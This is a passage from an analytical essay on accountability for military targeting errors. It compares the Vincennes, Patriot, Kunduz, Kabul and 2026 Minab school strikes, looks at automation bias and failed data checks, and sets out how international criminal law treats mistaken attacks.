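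The altitude error is harder to explain. A petty officer who was sure he was tracking an F-14 called out falling altitudes whenever the voice circuit was free, eventually shouting them, although his own screen would have shown a climb. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress rejects data that do not fit what they already believe. Fogarty also offered a simpler possibility, that the petty officer may have read out the distance to the aircraft, which was falling, and others may have mistaken it for the altitude.

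The timeline also shows that the airliner briefly carried the track number 4474 before it became 4131. About two minutes before the launch, when 4474 belonged to a different aircraft 110 nautical miles away, an operator on the *Vincennes* called up that number for five seconds. The distant aircraft was flying at 448 knots, and the crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445. The match may be a coincidence, but when track numbers are reused, a crew could plausibly attribute accurate data about one aircraft to another.

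Nobody caught the error in the remaining minute or so. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence could have read the altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed on the reports without looking. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Three other crew members supported the petty officer's report of a descent, but Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. The large displays Rogers was watching could not show altitude. When one officer stood up and said the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it and kept fighting the gunboats.

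The crew of the frigate *Sides*, a less sophisticated ship without Aegis about 18 miles away, judged the aircraft better. Two crew members identified it as a civilian flight. Their captain had heard the *Vincennes* report an F-14 but correctly considered the aircraft no threat, based on its course relative to his own ship, the absence of radar emissions, past experience, and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. His task was easier, since nobody was shooting at him and the aircraft was not heading straight for the *Sides*.

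Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, agreed that the final report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted this, because an F-14 could also attack from 13,000 feet, and the aircraft had come from a military airfield and ignored every warning. He thought Rogers could suspect a link between the aircraft and the gunboats "until proved otherwise".

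Treating an unidentified aircraft as hostile set a very low threshold for firing, and the airliner's crew had little chance of proving that they were not a threat. The pilot was probably not monitoring the civilian distress frequency, and some of the warnings went out on a military one. One warning was addressed to an "Iranian F-14". More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week, so the rule was bound to put some of them at risk. Rogers had intended to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until the aircraft was at about half that distance.

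A better radar would therefore have made little difference. An altitude reading on the large display, or a console whose listening range followed the selected aircraft, might have saved the airliner, and Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider both changes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) overstate what Aegis did when they write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it correctly identified a civilian aircraft. Crowe said that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Aegis measured the aircraft's movements, and the ship's crew had to infer what the aircraft was.

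The officers who accepted the false altitude trusted a colleague and did not check what Aegis was displaying. They do not seem to have distrusted the system, although the same paper treats the case as an example of bias against automation.

Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. Crist nevertheless sent the air-defence officer a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to verify what he told Rogers. Crowe objected that such a letter is meant to be a private lesson, which the publicity made impossible, and that the officer was not culpable. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the letter withdrawn. No other sanction followed, although relatives of the victims later sued.

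Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that Aegis would be blamed, but that the blame fell on the crew instead. This fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, except that the crew received only public blame, because their superiors decided they had acted reasonably.

### Patriot and the RAF Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and Dave Williams. This time the Patriot system misclassified the aircraft, and its operators accepted the classification.

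The Patriot battery's radar tracked the descending jet correctly, but its computer classified the track as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen showed it heading straight for the battery. The system sent a transponder query and received no reply. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage.

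The RAF's board of inquiry found several causes, and people had created most of them long before that minute. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but should have been much narrower and based on those Iraq was known to have. In signal detection terms, someone had set the threshold too low for this war. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for one of the two relevant transponder modes. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit warning did not reveal.

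The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Patriot system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and this crew also believed that a missile was coming at them.

A missing transponder reply was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted transponder mode had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises before the war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of fighting, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Even a 1 percent failure rate would have left about 410 friendly flights without a transponder reply.

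The same figures give very different error rates depending on what one counts. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in the war, the Tornado and, eleven days later, an American F-18. That is only about one for every 20,000 friendly sorties. But American batteries engaged just 11 targets in total, so 18 percent of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. A commander deciding whether to trust a particular "missile" symbol needs the error rate per engagement.

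John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two main operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if the operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft to mistake for enemies. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

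Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage every step, so Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army came out of the war confident in the system, and over the next decade it gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Patriot's track classification had failed in some operational tests, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that this information did not reach the operators' training. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training based on "rote drills" and called the system "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft.

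The sources disagree about who fired at the Tornado. Hawley traces the accident to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, while the Ministry of Defence says that the Patriot crew launched the missile. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed the system's mistaken identification. By the definitions used earlier, Patriot would count as an autonomous weapon in automatic mode and as decision support in its other mode. The distinction may have made very little difference to the Tornado's crew. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whichever mode is selected.

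Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, notes that writers often cite the shootdown as an example of automation bias. It only partly fits Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, because the crew had little access to contrary evidence. Officers at headquarters might have recognised the jet, but the crew had only one minute to ask them, over a poor radio link. Scepticism would have helped only if the crew had used that time to wait or call someone.

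Adding a human check did not prevent the F-18 accident. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that they could check the target before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be ready, apparently intending only to prepare. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that it would. The missile's seeker found an F-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the jet's pilot died.

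The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Approval could take longer than a ballistic missile's flight, so this effectively removed Patriot from the war. No more missiles came. In less than two weeks, the American military had gone from trusting Patriot too much to barely using it. Because the Air Force imposed the change, it does not necessarily show that the operators had lost confidence in the system.

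The Ministry of Defence's summary lists technical and procedural recommendations for the Tornado case but no sanctions. A coroner later called Williams's death "entirely avoidable" (BBC News, *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'*, 2006). In the F-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the headquarters officer because it found there had been enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

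### The Kunduz hospital

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew meant to hit a government intelligence compound about 400 metres away, which the Taliban had captured. An AC-130 circles its target, watches it through powerful night cameras and fires from the side, so the crew had a far longer and clearer view than a fast-jet pilot would have had.

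General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, described the chain of errors in November 2015, and US Central Command published a redacted investigation the following April. The crew had taken off more than an hour early to help troops in trouble, without the usual briefing or the list of protected sites. During the flight, a communications failure stopped them from sending video or exchanging electronic messages. They then believed that someone had fired a missile at them, so they moved several miles further out, where their targeting system was less accurate.

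When the crew entered the compound's coordinates, the system pointed to an open field. They rightly concluded that this was wrong, looked for the nearest large building that matched the description they had from the ground, and settled on the hospital. The American commander on the ground could not see it, so neither he nor the crew realised they were talking about different places.

When the gunship returned to its original orbit, the same targeting system pointed to the correct compound. By then the crew were sure of the building they had picked from the description, and they did not recheck the coordinates, although they saw no hostile activity at the hospital. They were wrong to ignore the system at this point. Their earlier distrust had been justified, but calibrated trust required them to notice that the conditions behind the first error had changed.

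The crew's headquarters at Bagram had one more chance to stop the attack when the crew sent it the hospital's coordinates about a minute before firing. Staff there had access to a list that included the hospital, but nobody noticed the match. MSF telephoned American officers about ten minutes into the attack, and the firing continued for several more minutes.

Of the four cases, Kunduz is the strongest argument for better technology. A working data link could have delivered the missing list, and simple software could have checked the coordinates against it in less than a second. Such a check works without anyone judging from the air whether a building looks like a hospital, provided the list is accurate. The Americans had an accurate list in Kunduz but not in Belgrade.

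Sixteen American service members, including a general, received administrative or disciplinary measures ranging from counselling and retraining to letters of reprimand and removal from command. Nobody faced criminal charges. General Votel, who announced the results, said that some of those involved had failed to comply with the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military did not consider the attack a war crime, because the crew did not know they were firing on a hospital.

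### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a family's courtyard in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans outside Kabul airport.

Intelligence reports had warned of another attack, possibly involving a white Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul. American drones followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours. The video accurately showed him visiting several buildings, picking up other men and loading containers. Those watching thought he was preparing a bomb. Reporters from The New York Times later reconstructed his day from security footage and interviews, and found that he had been driving colleagues to work and taking water home to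 his family.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed "execution errors, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Unlike automation bias, it can occur without a machine recommendation. The analysts in Kabul had formed a belief from intelligence reports and then interpreted hours of drone footage to fit it.

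A calculation with invented numbers shows why more watching can make this worse. Suppose the odds that a particular car belongs to a bomber are 1 to 100. Analysts then see eight things, such as a stop at an unfamiliar house or a man lifting something heavy, each 1.1 times as likely if the driver is a bomber as if he is innocent. Together these should raise the probability from about 1 percent to 2 percent. If the analysts treat each one as twice as likely for a bomber, they will arrive at 72 percent. After four more such observations they will be 98 percent sure, when the correct figure is about 3 percent.

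The analysts in this example see real actions, and each exaggerates only a little at a time. Their error is failing to ask how often innocent people do the same things. Finding out who owned the buildings Ahmadi visited would have been more useful than watching him load another container.

A child was visible on the video about two minutes before the missile launch. Said thought the child was easy to miss at the time, though visible to someone who knew where to look. Software might have spotted the child, just as Maven later picked out a shepherd faster than an analyst had, and the operators might then have held fire. But spotting the child would not have corrected their belief about the car, and they might have struck Ahmadi later on the road.

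Said recommended assigning someone to challenge the prevailing interpretation before a strike, improving communication, and checking better for civilians. He found no violation of the law and no criminal negligence. In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendations, and the Pentagon confirmed that nobody would face punishment.

### Errors in both directions

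| Case | What the sensors showed | What people believed | Where the error entered | Equipment that might have helped | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | A climbing aircraft, and one stray military code | A diving F-14 | Misplaced listening range, false altitude reports | Altitude on the large display | One letter, later withdrawn |
| Tornado, 2003 | A descending aircraft with no transponder reply | A missile aimed at the battery | Broad classification criteria, transponder fault | Working transponder and communications | None reported |
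| Kunduz, 2015 | First an open field, then the correct building | A compound held by the Taliban | Inaccurate coordinates, then reliance on a description | Data link, automatic check against protected sites | Measures against 16 people, none criminal |
| Kabul, 2021 | A man making stops and loading containers | A bomber preparing an attack | Interpretation of the video | Software to detect people, perhaps | None |

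A rule to follow the machine would probably have saved the passengers of Flight 655 if it had made the officers read the altitude that Aegis displayed. Under the same rule, the crew of the Tornado would still have died. A rule to rely on human judgement fails in the case of Flight 655, because the sailors on the *Vincennes* sincerely believed what they reported. Neither rule works for the whole flight at Kunduz, and in Kabul there was no machine recommendation to follow.

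In every case, an independent source could have helped check the dominant belief. The captain of the *Sides* had his own radar, air controllers knew about the returning Tornado, staff at Bagram had the list with the hospital on it, and Ahmadi's employer could have explained his day. It is easier to tell afterwards which source would have helped, and people with a minute to decide could not have consulted them all, which is a reason to arrange such checks in advance or let software make them.

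Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita attribute part of the difference between the two air-defence cases to the organisations involved. The Navy trained Aegis crews to make decisions themselves and to expect some of the equipment to fail, while the Army encouraged Patriot crews to rely on the system. The explanation is plausible, but one Navy accident and a few Army ones, 15 years apart, cannot show which policy is safer.

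Hawley's recommendation falls between the two policies. He wants crews to build trust through experience, separately for each kind of situation, and to train on difficult cases in which the system is wrong. He would still use a highly automated mode against a mass attack by ballistic missiles, where crews who insisted on checking every target could be overwhelmed. The same mode is much more dangerous when many friendly aircraft are flying. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's help after the 2003 accidents, described supervising the system as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley doubts that even good training would make people reliable supervisors of a machine that is nearly always right.

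### Few sanctions

The number of deaths did not determine the punishment. The *Vincennes* killed 290 people, and the only sanction was a letter that the Pentagon withdrew. Kunduz led to the most sanctions, perhaps because the crew and their headquarters had skipped specific required steps. A letter of reprimand can end an officer's career, but no one in these cases went to prison.

One reason is that investigators mainly asked whether each person had acted reasonably on the information they had. Crowe considered relying on subordinates' reports "an absolute necessity" in battle, although Crist had wanted the air-defence officer to check them. If Crowe is right, a false report can pass through several people without any of them being at fault, and this becomes easier as the team grows.

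Investigators also found causes outside the crew's control, such as the Patriot's classification criteria and the short training courses. Hawley traces these to decisions developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The published findings led to new procedures and equipment changes, but they include no record of any designer or senior planner being sanctioned for those decisions.

Because sanctions were also rare after earlier strikes, a lack of punishment after a strike involving AI does not by itself show that AI created a responsibility gap. Nobody was punished in 1988 either, when a petty officer was shouting out altitudes. To show that AI makes the problem worse, critics would need evidence that it reduces the number of people who could have known better or makes it harder to discover what they knew.

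### What investigations leave out

Armed forces rarely investigate strikes that go well, so these cases cannot show how often people or machines make mistakes. Nobody counted how often a ship's crew correctly doubted their equipment, or how often a drone team watched a suspicious car for hours and decided its driver was harmless. The Patriot case is unusual because the Defense Science Board published the number of friendly flights.

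Recorded near misses can fill some of the gap. On 8 June 1988, less than a month before the *Vincennes* fired, the American warship *Halyburton* repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight that was landing in Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and nearly collided with another airliner. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested and the American embassy apologised. The incident was a warning that American ships could not communicate safely with airliners or reliably tell them from threats.

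The force that made the mistake also conducted most of these inquiries. After Kunduz, MSF asked for an independent international commission to investigate, but none did because the American and Afghan governments did not consent. Official first accounts have also been unreliable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had told the public that Flight 655 was diving, flying at over 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor, and Fogarty found all three claims wrong. Crowe then reviewed Fogarty's report and argued that the altitude error had probably not mattered. He later acknowledged on American television that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters, although its crew, in warnings to the airliner, had said it was in international waters. General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the Kabul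 strike "righteous", and the Pentagon admitted the mistake only after journalists had published their evidence.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check what these investigations found. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and censors removed the rules of engagement from the public version of Fogarty's. Even close allies can struggle to get information. The House of Commons *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* describes another accident in March 2003, in which an American aircraft killed a British soldier. The United States did not release even a heavily redacted report until September 2005.

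Recordings are the best protection against a false official account. Shortly after firing, the *Vincennes* reported that it had shot down an F-14, and it later reported that the aircraft had been descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. Several crew members remembered a similar altitude. Fogarty rejected their account because the Aegis tapes showed that the airliner did not descend through 7,800 feet until 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

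## The 2026 strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. American forces were using the Maven Smart System to plan their strikes, so people soon asked whether AI had chosen the school. The Pentagon has investigated the attack but kept its findings secret, and much of what the public knows about the cause comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

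### The attack and the dead

The bombing of Iran began at 9.45 that morning, according to American officials cited by Amnesty International (2026). The provincial governor said the missiles hit the school an hour later. A teacher who survived put the time at about 11.16, in testimony that Airwars (2026) collected. The staff had heard that a war had started and were sending the children home, but many parents had half an hour or less to fetch them. A second missile followed the first within a minute. A Red Crescent doctor said it hit the area where the principal had taken pupils to shelter.

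Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. In April the prosecutor of Minab County gave a total of 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and an unborn child. Airwars has identified at least 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Senators referred to 175 children and teachers in a letter published by the Office of Senator Luján (2026). Iranian state media have reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Egypt Independent.

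The lower figures are more reliable because they are based on lists of names. The prosecutor said that earlier reports had put the total death toll at 168, so the figure of 182 may come from mistaking that total for the number of children and then adding the adults. The school taught both boys and girls, although news reports often call it a girls' school. Boys had classes on the ground floor and girls on the floor above, and 73 of the 120 pupils on the prosecutor's list were boys.

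The missiles seem to have hit what their crews aimed at. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded within a week that the attackers had used highly accurate guided weapons and that none had gone astray. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that military investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible for hitting the school with a Tomahawk cruise missile. As in Belgrade in 1999, an accurate weapon hit the wrong target. A Tomahawk also has no pilot who might notice a playground and call off the attack.

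### How a school stayed on the target list

The building had once been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Futurism reports that satellite images analysed by The New York Times show that the Iranians fenced the school off from the base between 2013 and 2016. They also added walls and a separate entrance. The American military had at least nine years before the attack to detect these changes.

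The records on the school had not been corrected. According to New York Times reporting summarised by Gizmodo, the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school as a target and passed the label to US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. In March investigators did "not yet fully understand" how the bad information had got through. They were also looking at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which examines satellite images and develops Maven's image recognition.

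Years before the strike, an intelligence analyst in the American government noticed that the site looked different and wrote a note about it. The note was in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database, so the people who prepared the strike missed it. The Decoder attributes this account to the Los Angeles Times, which described the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures investigators had found.

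Several later checks could have saved the school. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article for the news site Semafor, former military officials explain how such a target would normally be vetted before an attack. The base was probably a deliberate target on a list that the United States had built over decades. Central Command maintained the list, and military lawyers reviewed it. In the last day or two before the strike, human reviewers would have looked at the target again. If they saw anything odd, they could have had software compare old and new images pixel by pixel.

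But the reviewers had little reason to notice anything odd if the images in the file were old. The officials did not know whether anyone had asked for the comparison. An internet search would have revealed the school, since even Iranian business listings mentioned it.

Short deadlines explain only part of this failure, because the people who maintained the list had years to check it. Whoever reviewed the school that week may have had very little time, since American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

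### From AI to humans and back again

People suspected AI first. The public already knew that the military had used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, and Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon. On 12 March more than 120 Democrats in Congress wrote to Hegseth about the strike. According to Common Dreams, they asked whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and added, "If so, did a human verify the accuracy of this target?"

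Officials then blamed human error. Some told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. On 18 March Albergotti reported that former officers and others familiar with the campaign blamed the thousands of people who collect intelligence and compile target lists. By this account, they had failed to spot changes in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software can read far more than analysts can.

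That argument is about how software could have helped, not what the software in use did. A program that compares images will find a new wall only if somebody gives it recent images of the right place. Albergotti's sources described the usual procedure for a planned target, but nobody has confirmed that staff followed it in Minab.

A month later, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof made a broader case against blaming the software in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). She grouped Minab with the strikes on the Kunduz hospital and the family in Kabul. The comparison is useful because neither of those strikes is known to have involved modern AI.

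AI returned to the list of causes in September, when Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review had named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. This summary of the report comes from *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), although its headline mentions only AI. A French site went further and said the strike originated with Palantir's AI. Iran's state broadcaster used a more accurate headline, *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (Press TV, 2026).

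The March and September accounts could both be true. Albergotti's sources explained how the school got on the list, while overreliance on AI would help explain why nobody took it off. People could have made the original error long before Maven existed, and others could later have skipped a check because they trusted Maven to do it.

Relying on something is a human act, so "overreliance on AI" does not mean that a machine was at fault. The phrase could describe a tired analyst who accepted a recommendation too quickly, or a general who cut a review team because the software was supposed to replace it. These are failures by different people, and we cannot tell from the four causes in Bloomberg's report which of them occurred.

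### Which facts rest on unnamed officials

Outsiders can check the satellite images, the names of the dead and the public traces of the school. ProPublica reports that open-source investigators also found video showing that an American-made Tomahawk was probably responsible. Official statements add little. President Trump first blamed Iran and later said that he did not "know enough about it". By June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the nearby base.

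Journalists relied on unnamed sources for the finding of American responsibility, the Defense Intelligence Agency's label, the analyst's note and AI's role. Unnamed sources also claimed that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American forces had hit the school. An official who spoke to the Associated Press made a weaker claim, that the military almost immediately had evidence of a strike on the site of the school, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

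Several news organisations independently reported that the data was outdated, and the satellite images fit their accounts, so this is probably true. The evidence about AI is weaker because it depends on officials who may have had reasons to blame a contractor's software, just as those who blamed the analysts in March may have wanted to protect the software. Only the full investigation, perhaps with the help of Maven's data tags, could show how the system handled the entry.

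### Who was checking the date?

Bloomberg also reported that some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated data, but Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data.

Both may have been sincere. A company that builds a map does not normally send people to inspect every place on it, and an officer who has heard that a system combines all the available intelligence may well assume that it compares the dates of that intelligence. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, two weeks after the strike, Cameron Stanley of the Pentagon described Maven as a system that merges data into one picture and proposes ways to attack each target. A system can do both very well even when the target is a school.

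If Bloomberg's account is right, the staff made an error of omission. They took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was current, but a system that never checks dates gives no warning when an entry is out of date. Telling staff to be sceptical of Maven's recommendations would not have helped much, because they needed to know which checks it did not perform.

At every stage, people seem to have relied on someone else to make sure the target information was correct. Central Command received a label from an intelligence agency and could assume that the agency kept it up to date. The agency could assume that attack planners would look at new images first. The analyst who wrote the note could assume that somebody would act on it, and a commander who saw a target on a reviewed list could assume that the review had checked the label.

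Suppose four offices handle an entry, and each would notice an outdated one 70 percent of the time if it compared the entry with a recent image. Fewer than one outdated entry in 100 gets through if all four look, but every one gets through if each office leaves the job to another. The file carries four approvals in both cases, so a commander cannot tell from them whether anyone looked.

The missing check would not have taken much work. At fifteen minutes each, comparing 1,000 targets with recent images takes 250 hours, or one working day for about 31 people. Software could do the first part almost instantly by listing every target that nobody had compared with a new image in the past year. Someone would have to request that feature, and the database would only need to record the date of each target's last comparison.

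Larry Lewis, who analysed the drone strikes in Afghanistan, said that militaries rarely do. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), he said that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up the same errors. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told O'Connor that design flaws can have outsized effects when machines do so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. Both warnings fit journalists' accounts of Minab, in which an error sat in a database for years and did no harm until staff working at great speed attacked everything on the list.

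### What each party controlled

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | The label, and how often anyone reviewed it | That the school had been separate from the base since 2016 at the latest |
| The analyst who saw the change | Where to record it, and how hard to press for a correction | That the site had changed, but perhaps not that the note would go no further |
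| Palantir | How Maven displays data, and which warnings it offers | That customers would load old records, but probably nothing about this school |
| Central Command's targeting staff | The last review, and requests for new images | The age of the images if the file gave it, and the school from an internet search |
| The approving commander | The pace of attacks, and the time and staff for review | Whether anyone had checked old entries, though hardly the details of each target |
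| Officials who cut civilian-protection staff | How many people had the job of looking for civilians | That fewer people would be looking |

If these accounts are accurate, the analyst deserves the least blame, because the analyst noticed what others missed. Blaming the analyst would be fair only if they knew the note would not reach the database and could easily have corrected the entry. Whoever decided to keep the two systems separate, or left them separate after learning of the problem, bears more responsibility.

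The agency that supplied the label and the command that used it seem to bear the largest share of the responsibility. Each could have required a recent image before any attack on a fixed site, even without AI. If headquarters gave a reviewer a few minutes, an old image and no warning about its age, most of the fault lies with those who designed the review rather than with the reviewer.

A commander who approves hundreds of targets cannot know each one. But the commander controls the level of risk, by Himmelreich's test, and can slow down or ask what share of the list someone has checked that month. The commander could be to blame for not asking, even with no way of knowing about the school.

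Palantir's share of the blame, as distinct from any legal liability, depends on what it promised. If it told the military that Maven would catch outdated entries, the staff had good reason to rely on Maven for that. If the military never asked for that function and Palantir never claimed to provide it, the company has a much stronger defence. But it could still have foreseen that users would mistake a polished display for current information, and it could easily have put a date beside each target as a precaution.

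The staff cuts are harder to judge. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, as The Intercept (2026) reports. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had begun shutting down its civilian-harm programme although the law required it to keep one, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026).

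The entry had been wrong for years before these cuts began, so they did not cause the error, but they might explain why nobody caught it in the last year. Current and former staff of the programme told ProPublica that it was impossible to know whether a stronger team would have prevented the civilian deaths in Iran, though they thought it would have led to faster and more open inquiries. Their caution makes the claim more credible, since they had an interest in blaming the cuts for the deaths.

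This does not look like a responsibility gap in the strict sense, because several of these people could have found out what the building was or arranged for someone else to do so. Dividing the blame among them is harder, and requires evidence that the Pentagon has not released.

### The state of accountability

An unnamed official, in an account carried by Egypt Independent, said investigators had interviewed service members and given their findings to Central Command in April. The official said the later delay arose because investigators needed to look further, as the failures went back years and involved several layers. That explanation is plausible, but The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon itself had held up one of the reviews.

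In July Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand called on the administration to disclose the findings within a week (ARY News, *Probe of Iran school strike release demanded*, 2026). In October Bloomberg wrote that the report had been almost finished for months, and that advisers to Hegseth had told staff it would be withheld until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest (summarised in Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). Asked on 20 October what he had to say to the families, Hegseth replied that the investigation was still going on, "and when it's time to release it, we will" (Rupar, 2026).

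On 26 November, after the elections and almost nine months after the strike, O'Connor reported that the findings were still secret. It is unclear whether the military has disciplined anyone. Within seven months of the attack on the Kunduz hospital, the military had published a redacted investigation and announced disciplinary measures. The Minab inquiry may be more complicated, since it has to trace records across several agencies and many years, but that does not explain waiting for an election.

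Officials told The Intercept that the Pentagon also does not allow the nine specialists left at its civilian-protection centre to investigate major incidents such as this one.

Members of Congress have asked for more than the report. In May and June, five senators introduced bills on military AI before the Senate took up the annual defence authorisation bill, and Just Security said the final law was increasingly likely to include substantive rules. On 16 September, witnesses at a hearing in Washington discussed whether human approval is enough to control AI-enabled decisions. This was probably the hearing announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a human rights body of the House of Representatives. The commission had invited Feldstein, two human rights organisations, a governance specialist and an ethicist. Its witness list included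 nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir, whose staff could have said what Maven displayed.

The witnesses' warning about approval applies to Minab, but speed is only part of the reason. An officer with an hour to review the target could still have approved it if the file held only the old images. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, urge legislators to press defence officials on how they use AI for targeting and what protects civilians from it. The March letter's question, whether AI identified the school as a target, is too narrow. The Pentagon could truthfully answer no and reveal nothing important about the review. Legislators would learn more by asking when anyone last compared the entry with a new image, whether Maven showed that date, and whose job it was to check. The Democrats who have been asking will be in a stronger position to insist on answers after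 the Republican defeats in November.

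## What law and military rules say about who answers

Parents from Minab who wanted to bring a court case over the strike on the school would have to choose a defendant: the officer who approved the target, that officer's superiors, the company that supplied the software, or the United States. The law sets a different test for each. If everyone involved believed a strike was lawful, most of these tests would not be met, and this would usually be true even if nobody had used software. As of 2025, Bo knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting, so lawyers are still predicting how courts will apply rules written for other weapons.

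### The officer who approves the strike

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes, including intentionally directing an attack against civilians. For this crime, a prosecutor must prove that an officer directed an attack, that its object was civilians taking no direct part in the fighting, and that the officer intended this. As Coco explains, an officer's belief in a machine's false classification will usually rule out both knowledge that the target was civilian and intent to attack civilians.

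At the ICC, an officer's mistake can be an excuse if it is honest, even if it is unreasonable. If the mistake is absurd, judges may conclude that the officer is lying about it. If they believe the officer, carelessness alone is not enough for a conviction. The mistake must also concern something that matters legally, so someone who means to kill one civilian and hits another has no excuse.

It is also a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A footnote to the court's rules requires that the accused actually judged that the harm would be excessive. An officer who accepts a program's low estimate without thinking has probably made no such judgement. The rule therefore gives more protection to an officer who never considers the estimate than to one who considers it, has doubts and goes ahead.

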